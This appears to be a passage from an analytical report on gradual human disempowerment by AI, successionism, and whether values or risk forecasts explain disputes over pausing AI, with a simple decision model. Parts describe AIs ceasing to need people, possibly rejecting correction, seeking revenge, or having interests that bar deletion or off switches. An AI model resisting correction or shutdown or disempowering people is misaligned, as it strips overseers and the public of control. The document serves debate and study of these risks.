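Unlike horses, people own property, so they could live on rent and dividends even if their labour were worthless, as long as their property rights lasted. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that humans and machines don't need to share values if they both accept the same law, and that people could then live on a retirement income from what they own. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if machines earn no wages, everything they produce belongs to their human owners, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them and give the money to people.

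Many people would retire on very little. According to the World Inequality Report 2022, the poorer half of the world's adults own an average of about $4,100. At a return of 5 per cent, that would provide 56 cents a day. AI might raise returns, but even at 50 per cent the income would be less than $6 a day, and people with debts and no savings would get nothing. The retirement Hanson describes would work well for people who already have a pension, but everyone else would need support from taxes or charity.

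The machines would also have to keep respecting human property. If AI is only a tool, as Andreessen believes, this is no harder to ensure than it is now. An AI with its own goals might still obey the law because it needs the same law to deal with other AIs. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein would give AIs more reason to obey it by letting them own property and make contracts. But they exclude the most capable AIs, which, in a passage Mohseni quotes, "may simply not need anything from humans".

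Property rights can be secure for one group while another loses its own. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. Georgia gave the land to settlers by lottery anyway, and by 1839 the army had driven most of the Cherokee out, while the settlers' own property rights remained secure.

Mohseni explains when an AI that cared nothing for people would have a selfish reason to treat them better than that. Suppose people need a tenth of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. The AI gains by giving them a tenth only while it would produce less than nine-tenths as much without their help. After that, they could still insist on their share if they were able to destroy more than a tenth of what the AI produces, but a more capable AI would be harder to hurt. A peaceful agreement could leave people worse off than if AI had never existed,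 because they would accept any terms that were better than a fight they were sure to lose.

### Institutions that no longer need people

People might lose their influence without ever negotiating with an AI. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that ordinary improvements in AI could be enough, with no rebellion or sudden leap in ability. On this account, states, economies and cultures have served people partly because they depended on human work and thought. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need staff, and cultures need members who work and raise children if they are to last. As AI takes over the work, these institutions have less reason to serve people, and the effects add up. For example, a company that has replaced its workers pays a larger share of taxes, so the government has more reason to listen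 to the company and less reason to listen to the workers.

Countries that depend on oil income offer a partial test. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government funded by AI to states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman, which earn most of their income from oil and so depend less on their citizens' labour. It claims that most people in these countries live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, whose citizens have long had cheap fuel and well-paid government jobs but cannot elect their government. The comparison therefore supports Buterin's fear of comfortable dependence more than a fear of destitution. Norway also depends partly on oil income, but it was a democracy long before it found oil, and its voters put much of the money into a public fund. This fits the paper's advice to tax AI early, while governments still need their citizens.

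*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose power in this way but doubts that everyone would. The leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies would still be in charge. If their AI was honest and did what they wanted, it would warn them before they lost control, and they would be few enough to agree on a response. The essay guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It also argues that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could be good for people, since humans are often selfish and incompetent.

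For nearly everyone, this reply only replaces one keeper with another. A person who depends on the charity of a few trillionaires is no safer than one who depends on machines, unless the trillionaires are kinder. The few might not stay in charge, either. British law still lets the King refuse to approve a bill, but no monarch has done so since 1708. Power passed to the people who did the governing, and the monarchs kept their palaces. Leaders who always took their AI's advice might end up in much the same position.

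Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that accounts of gradual disempowerment show society sliding towards disaster without real opposition. In his view they include only feedback that makes matters worse, although people who feel threatened by a technology often organise against it. He thinks fear of advanced AI might cause major conflict before the technology arrives. This is a good reason to doubt that the slide would be smooth. But strikes work because employers need the strikers, so a strike would achieve little against a company run by machines. Resistance is therefore much more likely to succeed early, which also weakens the suggestion in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people can wait and deal with the problem as it develops.

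*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AIs should hold property through corporations. In response to the worry that humans would be disempowered, it says they would keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. It also suggests that taxing AIs might do less economic harm than taxing humans, who may respond by working less. The vote protects people as long as officials and machines obey the result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes this formal authority from effective influence, and counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way of regaining their influence. By that test, people who hand most decisions to AI but could still take them back have not been permanently disempowered.

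### Who would call this survival?

At the smallest scale, machines would keep humans on a reserve and use the rest of the Earth for other things. The species would survive, and Shiller says a few small communities would be enough for that. Andreessen would be unlikely to accept this, since he wants 50 billion people and rising consumption for all of them.

A future like the Culture would also save people now alive, if its medicine arrived in time. It would give Thiel much of what he seems to want, and Musk evidently finds it attractive. Buterin would say that humans had survived but had lost what made survival worth working for. Andreessen should agree, by his own standards. He opposes a universal basic income because he thinks it would turn people into zoo animals, and the Minds provide a far more generous one.

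If people owned the machines, the machines would at least legally work for them, which is close to what Andreessen promises. Hanson would count this as success even if the machines' values were nothing like ours. Buterin would want to know how many people owned anything and whether they could still change the rules.

Verdon doesn't make human survival a condition of progress, so he wouldn't count any of these outcomes as a failure merely because humans had lost control. He might still dislike them, because he hopes for a symbiosis in which neither side is a parasite, and people who lived on machines' work and gave nothing back would be close to parasites.

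Successionists could agree that humans kept by AI had survived without thinking that their survival mattered much. In *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, Mindplex's review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the reviewer searches the book for a favourite argument for building superintelligence. The closest match is a question about whether humanity's death would be meaningful if something smarter replaced it. Moravec, too, saw a comfortable life among the machines as only humanity's retirement, with its death still to come.

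## How far the split over survival explains the split over policy

People with opposite views on human survival can support the same AI law, so their campaigns don't show how much those views affect policy. The effect of values is easiest to see when everything else stays fixed, as in the simple model below. The model is an illustration made for this report and doesn't come from any of the camps.

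### A model of the choice

Suppose a society can develop advanced AI quickly or after a delay. Let p be the chance that AI replaces humanity if development is fast, and q the chance if it is delayed. Let c be the share of the future's value that people lose by waiting, for example because some die of diseases that AI would have cured. A good future with humans has a value of 1, and a future with only machines has a value of w, which is 0 for someone who thinks such a future would be worthless and 1 for someone who thinks it would be as good as a human one.

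Going fast has an expected value of 1 − p(1 − w), and waiting has an expected value of (1 − c)(1 − q(1 − w)). Speed is therefore better when

1 − p(1 − w) > (1 − c)(1 − q(1 − w))

which is the same as

w > 1 − c / (p − (1 − c)q)

as long as p is greater than (1 − c)q. If p is 10 per cent, q is 5 per cent and c is 2 per cent, the break-even value of w is about 0.61. Two people who accept these forecasts will then disagree about policy if one thinks a machine-only future is worth half as much as a human one and the other thinks it is worth three-quarters as much.

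If p is 0.1 per cent and q is 0.05 per cent, speed scores higher than delay at every w from 0 to 1. Even someone who sees no value in a machine-only future gets 0.999 from speed and about 0.98 from delay. At this level of risk, Verdon and Buterin would have no reason to disagree about extinction, even with their different values.

The table shows the break-even value for other risks, assuming that delay halves the risk and still costs 2 per cent.

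| Chance of replacement under fast development | Worth of a machine-only future at which speed wins |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | any value from 0 upwards |
| 4% | more than 0.02 |
| 8% | more than 0.51 |
| 10% | more than 0.61 |
| 20% | more than 0.80 |
| 50% | more than 0.92 |

On these assumptions, values start to affect the choice when the risk reaches about 4 per cent. Rob Wiblin made a similar point when he interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours. He thought people should press ahead if the risk of rogue AI is one in 1,000, but that doing so would be "completely crazy" if it is one in two. Both put the risk near 10 per cent, which Wiblin called almost the most inconvenient number possible. Buterin compared this with Covid. He said nobody would have argued about how to respond to a disease as mild as flu or one that killed 45 per cent of patients, but people fought over Covid because it was in between.

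Values also affect c. If only people now alive count, and AI could have saved everyone who died during a delay, then a c of 2 per cent corresponds to a delay of about two years and eight months at the present death rate. Someone who cares equally about everyone who might live in the next billion years will think that even a ten-year delay loses almost nothing. For that person, delay is the better choice even when p is 0.1 per cent, unless a machine-only future is worth more than 99.99 per cent of a human one. A low estimate of the risk therefore supports speed only if a delay of a few years matters.

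Delay might also matter because AI could prevent other fatal disasters. If civilization has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of suffering such a disaster, waiting ten years carries about a 1 per cent risk. Wiblin counted reducing this risk among the benefits of speeding up.

The model assumes that humans either keep the future or lose it completely, which leaves out outcomes such as a comfortable life as dependants or a dictatorship. It also assumes that a delay would reduce the risk. If it wouldn't, so that q equals p, speed is the better choice at every w from 0 to 1. The model gives a machine civilization the same value whether engineers built it carefully or in a rush. And because the model only adds up value, a good enough machine future can make up for the deaths of 8 billion people, which is unacceptable under many moral theories.

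### Verdon and Buterin in 2026

Verdon and Buterin are the obvious test case because they disagree about both values and policy. The a16z crypto show released their 98-minute debate on 25 March 2026. Eddy Lazzarin, chief technology officer of a16z's crypto business, and Shaw Walters, founder of the software company Eliza Labs, also took part.

Both camps want technology to advance, and both fear that a few companies or governments will control AI. The a16z crypto show lists a chapter of about 18 minutes on open-source software, open hardware and AI that runs on people's own machines, but only an 8-minute chapter on whether to slow AI down.

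Verdon and Buterin disagree about whether anyone can steer technology. According to *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, an article that mixes an account of the debate with its own commentary, Verdon argued that broad competition is the best protection against a monopoly, while Buterin wanted people to build decentralized defences deliberately. The article adds that both positions face a problem because only a few companies make the chips for the largest AI systems. Neither competition among software firms nor a blockchain will change that. This part of the dispute is about how power spreads, and a person could take either side regardless of whether they thought human survival mattered.

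Buterin is not opposed to artificial general intelligence but thinks it would be safer in eight years than in four, according to Coinlive, which relays a report by the crypto news service PANews. He considered a four-year delay worthwhile and a 400-year delay unacceptable, but he doubted that humanity can really choose the eight-year path.

Someone who cared only about the long-term survival of the species could easily accept a wait of four hundred years, since the Earth should remain habitable for a billion. But everyone now alive would die before the wait ended. Buterin's limit makes sense if he also cares about living people, or about the generations who would have to go without the benefits.

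At the present death rate, about 3 per cent of the people now alive would die within four years. If the risk of replacement is 8 per cent, the lower end of Buterin's 2024 estimate for a terrible outcome, and a machine-only future is worth nothing, a four-year delay would be justified only if it cut the risk to below about 5.2 per cent. That condition is demanding but not absurd, and it is easier to meet if AI would have prevented only some of the deaths.

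Because Verdon believes there is almost no risk of extinction, it is impossible to tell from his policy how much his indifference to biology matters. If he accepted Buterin's estimate of 8 per cent, and delay would halve that risk but lose 2 per cent of the future's value, he would still choose speed as long as he thought a machine-only future was worth more than about half as much as a human one. If Buterin accepted Verdon's estimate, he would have little reason to slow AI down to avoid extinction, but he would still want to know who controlled it.

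### The same values, different policies

Andreessen and Buterin both want a future with many people in control of their machines. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin guessed that Buterin's "My techno-optimism" might be the only thing that Andreessen and an account devoted to AI warnings had both ever shared approvingly. But a16z opposes a pause, while Buterin wants governments to prepare one in case they need it.

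Drawings in Buterin's essay illustrate the difference. In his picture of ordinary techno-optimism, a bear chases a boy along a single road to a bright castle. The only mistake the boy can make is to slow down. In Buterin's own picture, the bear is still there, but the road forks and the other branch leads to a dark castle. The boy wants to reach the bright castle in both drawings, but in the second he could also take the wrong road.

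Andreessen's colleagues also argue mostly about what is likely or practical. In February 2026 his co-founder discussed whether AI can or should be paused, and recalled telling a Biden administration official that regulating AI means regulating mathematics, according to a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026). The firm's programme has since included an episode by Lazzarin, "The Case Against an AI Pause", which a16z lists beside the debate he moderated.

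Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, gave a more technical reason for calm on The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Safety Regulations*. He bases his expectations on history and on the complexity of the world. Some processes may be impossible to predict except by simulating every step, and if most important ones are like this, even a very intelligent machine could not plan far ahead of everyone else. The host replied that people find shortcuts all the time, and that AI already does so when it predicts protein shapes. Their disagreement is about computation, so someone who cares deeply about human survival could agree with Casado and see little reason to slow down.

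Some people who are very worried about extinction also oppose a pause. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues that even someone who cares only about preventing catastrophes should reject one. He thinks that politicians' current interest in a pause won't last, that the versions they would probably enact would seriously set back safety, and that campaigning for a pause makes the politics of AI worse. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies that Leicht offers a collection of claims more than an argument, and that he concedes the main point by admitting that a government could enact a pause. That overstates the admission, because a pause can be possible and still be badly designed. But Leicht still needs to show that bad versions are likely, which requires a prediction about what legislatures would do.

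### Different values, similar policies

Wanting machines to succeed humanity is not enough to make someone an accelerationist. Daniel Faggella hopes that a worthy successor will one day take over from humanity, but he has called for international governance of advanced AI, partly because companies and countries racing one another are unlikely to consider whether what they are building is worthy.

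His position is consistent once w can depend on how carefully people build the machines. Suppose a conscious machine civilization would be worth twice as much as a human one and an unconscious one would be worth nothing. If a hasty project has a one in four chance of producing consciousness, w is 0.5. If a careful project has a three in four chance, w is 1.5. Now suppose the chance of replacement is 10 per cent in both cases and delay costs 2 per cent. Speed is worth

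1 − 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.95

and delay is worth

0.98 × (1 − 0.1 × (1 − 1.5)) ≈ 1.03

Delay is the better choice for a successionist who cares what kind of machine replaces humans, although it does nothing to keep humans in charge. A successionist who would accept any intelligent machine has no such reason to wait.

Some people who want to slow AI down don't want humans to stay in control forever either. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes an open letter from the blogger Scott Alexander to the psychologist Steven Pinker. Alexander rejects a permanent ban on AI that is smarter than humans, which he says would leave people in "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". He supports Plan A, which would give scientists the time and resources to make superintelligence safe. In *AI 2040*, the scenario Plan A comes from, people eventually hand power to AIs they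 have good reason to trust.

Torres considers this another form of support for human extinction, although Alexander wants the delay so that the handover doesn't kill people. But Torres is right that many people don't fit the usual picture, in which those who side with humanity want caution and those who side with machines want speed. One reader of Alexander's letter was shocked to learn how many people in AI safety would prefer an AI utopia to ordinary human progress. Supporters of a permanent ban and supporters of Plan A would both vote for a five-year pause, but they would disagree about what to do after it ended.

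### What Musk said in 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that the AI industry must improve its models more slowly. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", as Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO* (2026) reported. On 5 October, Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

In August 2014, Elon Musk tweeted that he hoped people were "not just the biological boot loader", a tweet quoted at the start of Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. By early 2026 he was saying that humans are just a boot loader, according to The News International's *Elon Musk* (2026).

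Many readers took the October post as an endorsement of succession. In a reply that Torres reproduces, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the world's richest man was "ready to replace humans with machines". In *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026), Mother Jones took Musk to mean that humanity would fulfil its purpose by building an AI that tramples everyone on its way to colonizing the universe. The magazine asked Musk's company xAI whether succession was company policy and received no immediate answer. In February, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already concluded in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026) that Musk did not seem very concerned about human survival so long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent.

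IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gave a milder interpretation, that Musk had recast an old warning while still stressing the dangers of AI. His other remarks that month partly support this. He told his biographer Walter Isaacson that it seemed impossible for humans to stay in control if there were a million times more digital than biological intelligence, and that he hoped AI would be nice to us (Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026) gives the remarks in Spanish). He may be looking for a way to be glad of something he thinks he can't prevent. His hope that AI would be nice to us also suggests that he doesn't expect humans to disappear.

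The wording of the post allows both interpretations. Musk need not have meant that people should disappear, since a teacher can regard her pupils' achievements as her success without wishing to die before they happen. But superintelligence could spread to the stars without any humans alive, and by the standard in his post that would still count as success. So he seems closer to Verdon, who doesn't require human survival, than to Shiller, who argues for ending the species. This reading is tentative, because one sentence on social media is a poor guide to anyone's philosophy, and Mowshowitz calls Musk an unreliable narrator who often says things he knows to be false.

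The September endorsement is no easier to interpret. Musk was already calling people bootloaders at the start of the year, so a conversion to successionism can't explain why he abandoned caution in the three weeks after the endorsement. He might believe, like Faggella, that a successor needs careful preparation. Or the endorsement might have meant very little. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, points out that Musk gave up nothing by offering those three words, and that he had not defended the idea in the days after President Trump rejected it. Altman at least promised to admit independent evaluators to OpenAI. IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that Amodei's company is a major customer for Musk's data centres. That might explain Musk's politeness, but a supplier of computing power would normally want its customers to speed up.

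A change of forecast could also explain what Musk said. In July he told The Economist that the chance of AI contributing to human extinction was 10 to 20 per cent. He nevertheless concluded that nobody could realistically stop the technology and that it was better to keep building it, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us* (2026). In the model, this is the case where q equals p and moving fast is the better choice even for someone who values only humans. If he came to think in September that his rivals might slow down together, delay would have become more attractive without any change in his values. He hasn't said that this was his reason.

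### Risk, power and money

Different estimates of risk best explain the policy disagreements in these cases. Andreessen and Buterin have similar hopes but estimate the risk differently, and the difference between Verdon's and Buterin's estimates would be enough to divide them on policy even if they agreed about biology. The estimates must include the chance that a delay would work if they are to explain why Leicht takes catastrophe seriously and still opposes a pause. But policy preferences can also influence the estimates, since someone who dislikes regulation may find reassuring arguments about AI easier to believe.

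Distrust of governments is a serious alternative explanation for the split over policy. The introduction to the 80,000 Hours interview calls trust in authority the big "under-the-radar driver" of disagreements about AI. Buterin thinks accelerationists liked his essay because he took seriously their greatest fear, that a powerful organisation set up to control AI would become an inescapable tyranny.

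This fear can change the model's result. In the example where delay cuts the risk of replacement from 10 to 5 per cent but brings a 2 per cent loss, delay is better than speed if a machine-only future is worth nothing. But if a permanent dictatorship is also worth nothing, speed becomes better once the agency enforcing the delay has more than about a 3.2 per cent chance of becoming one. People who agree about the value of humanity and the danger from AI can therefore disagree about a pause because they trust officials to different degrees.

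Fast development could also lead to a dictatorship, so only the difference between the two risks matters. Buterin fears both the state and the leading AI company, and his proposals are meant to restrain both. That fear also explains why he and Verdon agree about open source despite their different values. Fear of concentrated power is less useful for predicting whether someone will support a pause, because people who share it disagree about where that power will come from.

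Nearly all of these figures have commercial interests that fit their policy positions, which limits how much those interests can explain about the split. Verdon runs Extropic, which develops computing hardware for AI. Musk plans a chip factory in Texas that he says will produce output worth at least $1 trillion, according to Mother Jones. Buterin made his reputation with a blockchain, and he recommends decentralized technology. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, and its policy staff argue about how large a system should be before rules apply to it, as in The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*. In another of the firm's episodes, two partners discussed how American politics moved from pausing AI to winning the race, and why open-source AI is a business strategy as well as an ideology, according to VoiceRank.

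Each of these people could have chosen his business because of his beliefs, rather than the other way round. Cases where beliefs conflict with financial interests are more informative. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help slow automated AI development, Khaleej Times reported. Many of them presumably stood to lose money if it succeeded. Andreessen could answer that established companies like rules that keep out competitors, but that argument is stronger for licences than for a slowdown of the most advanced systems, which those companies make themselves.

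The views of a few famous people can't show how much of the disagreement is due to each cause. These people are unusually rich, and reporters quote them because their opinions are striking. A survey could do better by asking accelerationists separately how bad human extinction would be if conscious machines survived, how likely extinction is, whether a pause would reduce the risk, and how much they trust their government. If people with the same forecasts and the same trust in government still chose different policies depending on how bad they thought such an extinction would be, values would have an effect of their own.

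### Living people as a reason for speed

Concern for human beings doesn't always favour caution. In his 2026 working paper "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence", Nick Bostrom asks when superintelligence should arrive if only the welfare of people who already exist matters. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will die without an enormous advance in medicine.

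His simplest calculation gives an average person about 40 more years without superintelligence. If it went well and kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect to live about 1,400 years. Building it would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below

1 − 40 / 1,400 ≈ 97%

This compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Waiting is usually a third option, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how fast the risk is falling. Suppose 0.75 per cent of people die each year, superintelligence could have saved all of them, and there is now a 20 per cent risk that it would kill everyone. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, it is worth waiting ten years, until the risk is about 7 per cent. After that, another year of waiting would lose more lives than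 it saved. If research removes only a fiftieth of the remaining risk each year, the best plan for people now alive is to accept the 20 per cent risk and go ahead at once.

A person who wants the human species to last would find that last conclusion appalling, because it puts at risk everyone who might ever live to save people alive today. Both people could truthfully say they were on humanity's side, but they disagree about which humans count, and that can lead them to opposite policies even when they agree on every forecast.

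Bostrom's advice is more cautious than the 97 per cent figure suggests. Under many of the assumptions he tries, he thinks developers should reach the necessary ability quickly, then pause briefly before using it fully. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. Someone like Thiel, who seems most concerned with escaping death, might find this advice attractive, particularly if he were old. It is also compatible with Buterin's limit of between four and 400 years.

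Besides one commenter's wish to escape death, prosperity is another human reason for haste. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that earlier generations also lost the world they grew up in and gained prosperity in return, and that the same trade would be welcome now. One reader agreed with much of this but saw little in it against slowing AI down, since growth above 10 per cent a year already looked close to inevitable. If so, haste would only make people rich a few years sooner, which justifies much less risk than making them rich at all.

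### Where values decide

A government can set the pace of AI development without deciding whether machines may replace people, but a company that trains an AI can't avoid the question so easily, because it has to choose the system's goals. Most AI companies try to align their systems with human values. In a Vox article that Torres quotes, the journalist Sigal Samuel describes successionists as people who think this is wrong, because the machines could become our moral superiors. Two engineers who agree on how fast to build a model could therefore give it incompatible instructions about whether to obey people who want to correct it.

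Musk's view of which values AI should have is more conventional than his post about bootloaders. He told Tablet Magazine in a December 2026 interview that he wanted AI to have American values, including freedom of thought and expression and a merit-based society, according to Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026). He admitted that these values are not shared worldwide. An AI that held them might still decide that it should have freedom of action too, so even a clear list of human values doesn't determine whether humans stay in charge.

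Values also affect views on what legal standing an AI should have. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, wrote in October that Musk had suggested AI models have moral patienthood, meaning that their interests count for their own sake. He asked Andreessen and others whether they thought Musk was right. The question bears on Andreessen's view that all the machines work for us. If a model's interests count, its owner may have no right to delete it, and a law requiring every system to have an off switch needs a justification that it wouldn't need for an ordinary machine.

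Musk's own argument for treating machines well was mostly about safety. He told an audience that month that torturing a superintelligence was probably not a good idea because it might want revenge, according to Newsbeast's *«Δεν είναι καλή ιδέα να βασανίζεις μια υπερνοημοσύνη, μπορεί να εκδικηθεί»* (2026). Someone who cares only about humans could accept that advice, but would differ from someone who also cares about machines over how to treat a machine that could suffer but was too weak to take revenge.

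People can also lose their jobs over their beliefs about AI replacing humanity. In 2025 an engineer reportedly left xAI after posting on X that he would accept a superintelligence taking humanity's place, and Musk reportedly attributed the departure to philosophical disagreements. The engineer had apparently not been arguing for a faster or slower schedule than xAI wanted. If the reports are right, the company cared about what its staff hoped to build as well as how quickly they could build it, although Musk himself was calling people bootloaders within a year.

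Other resignations are about risk. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", Khaleej Times reported. Yet Torres says he hinted in a later interview that most people would come to welcome a posthuman future if they understood it. If that account is right, Coxon objected to the risk that his former employers would kill everyone in pursuing a posthuman future, but not to that future itself.
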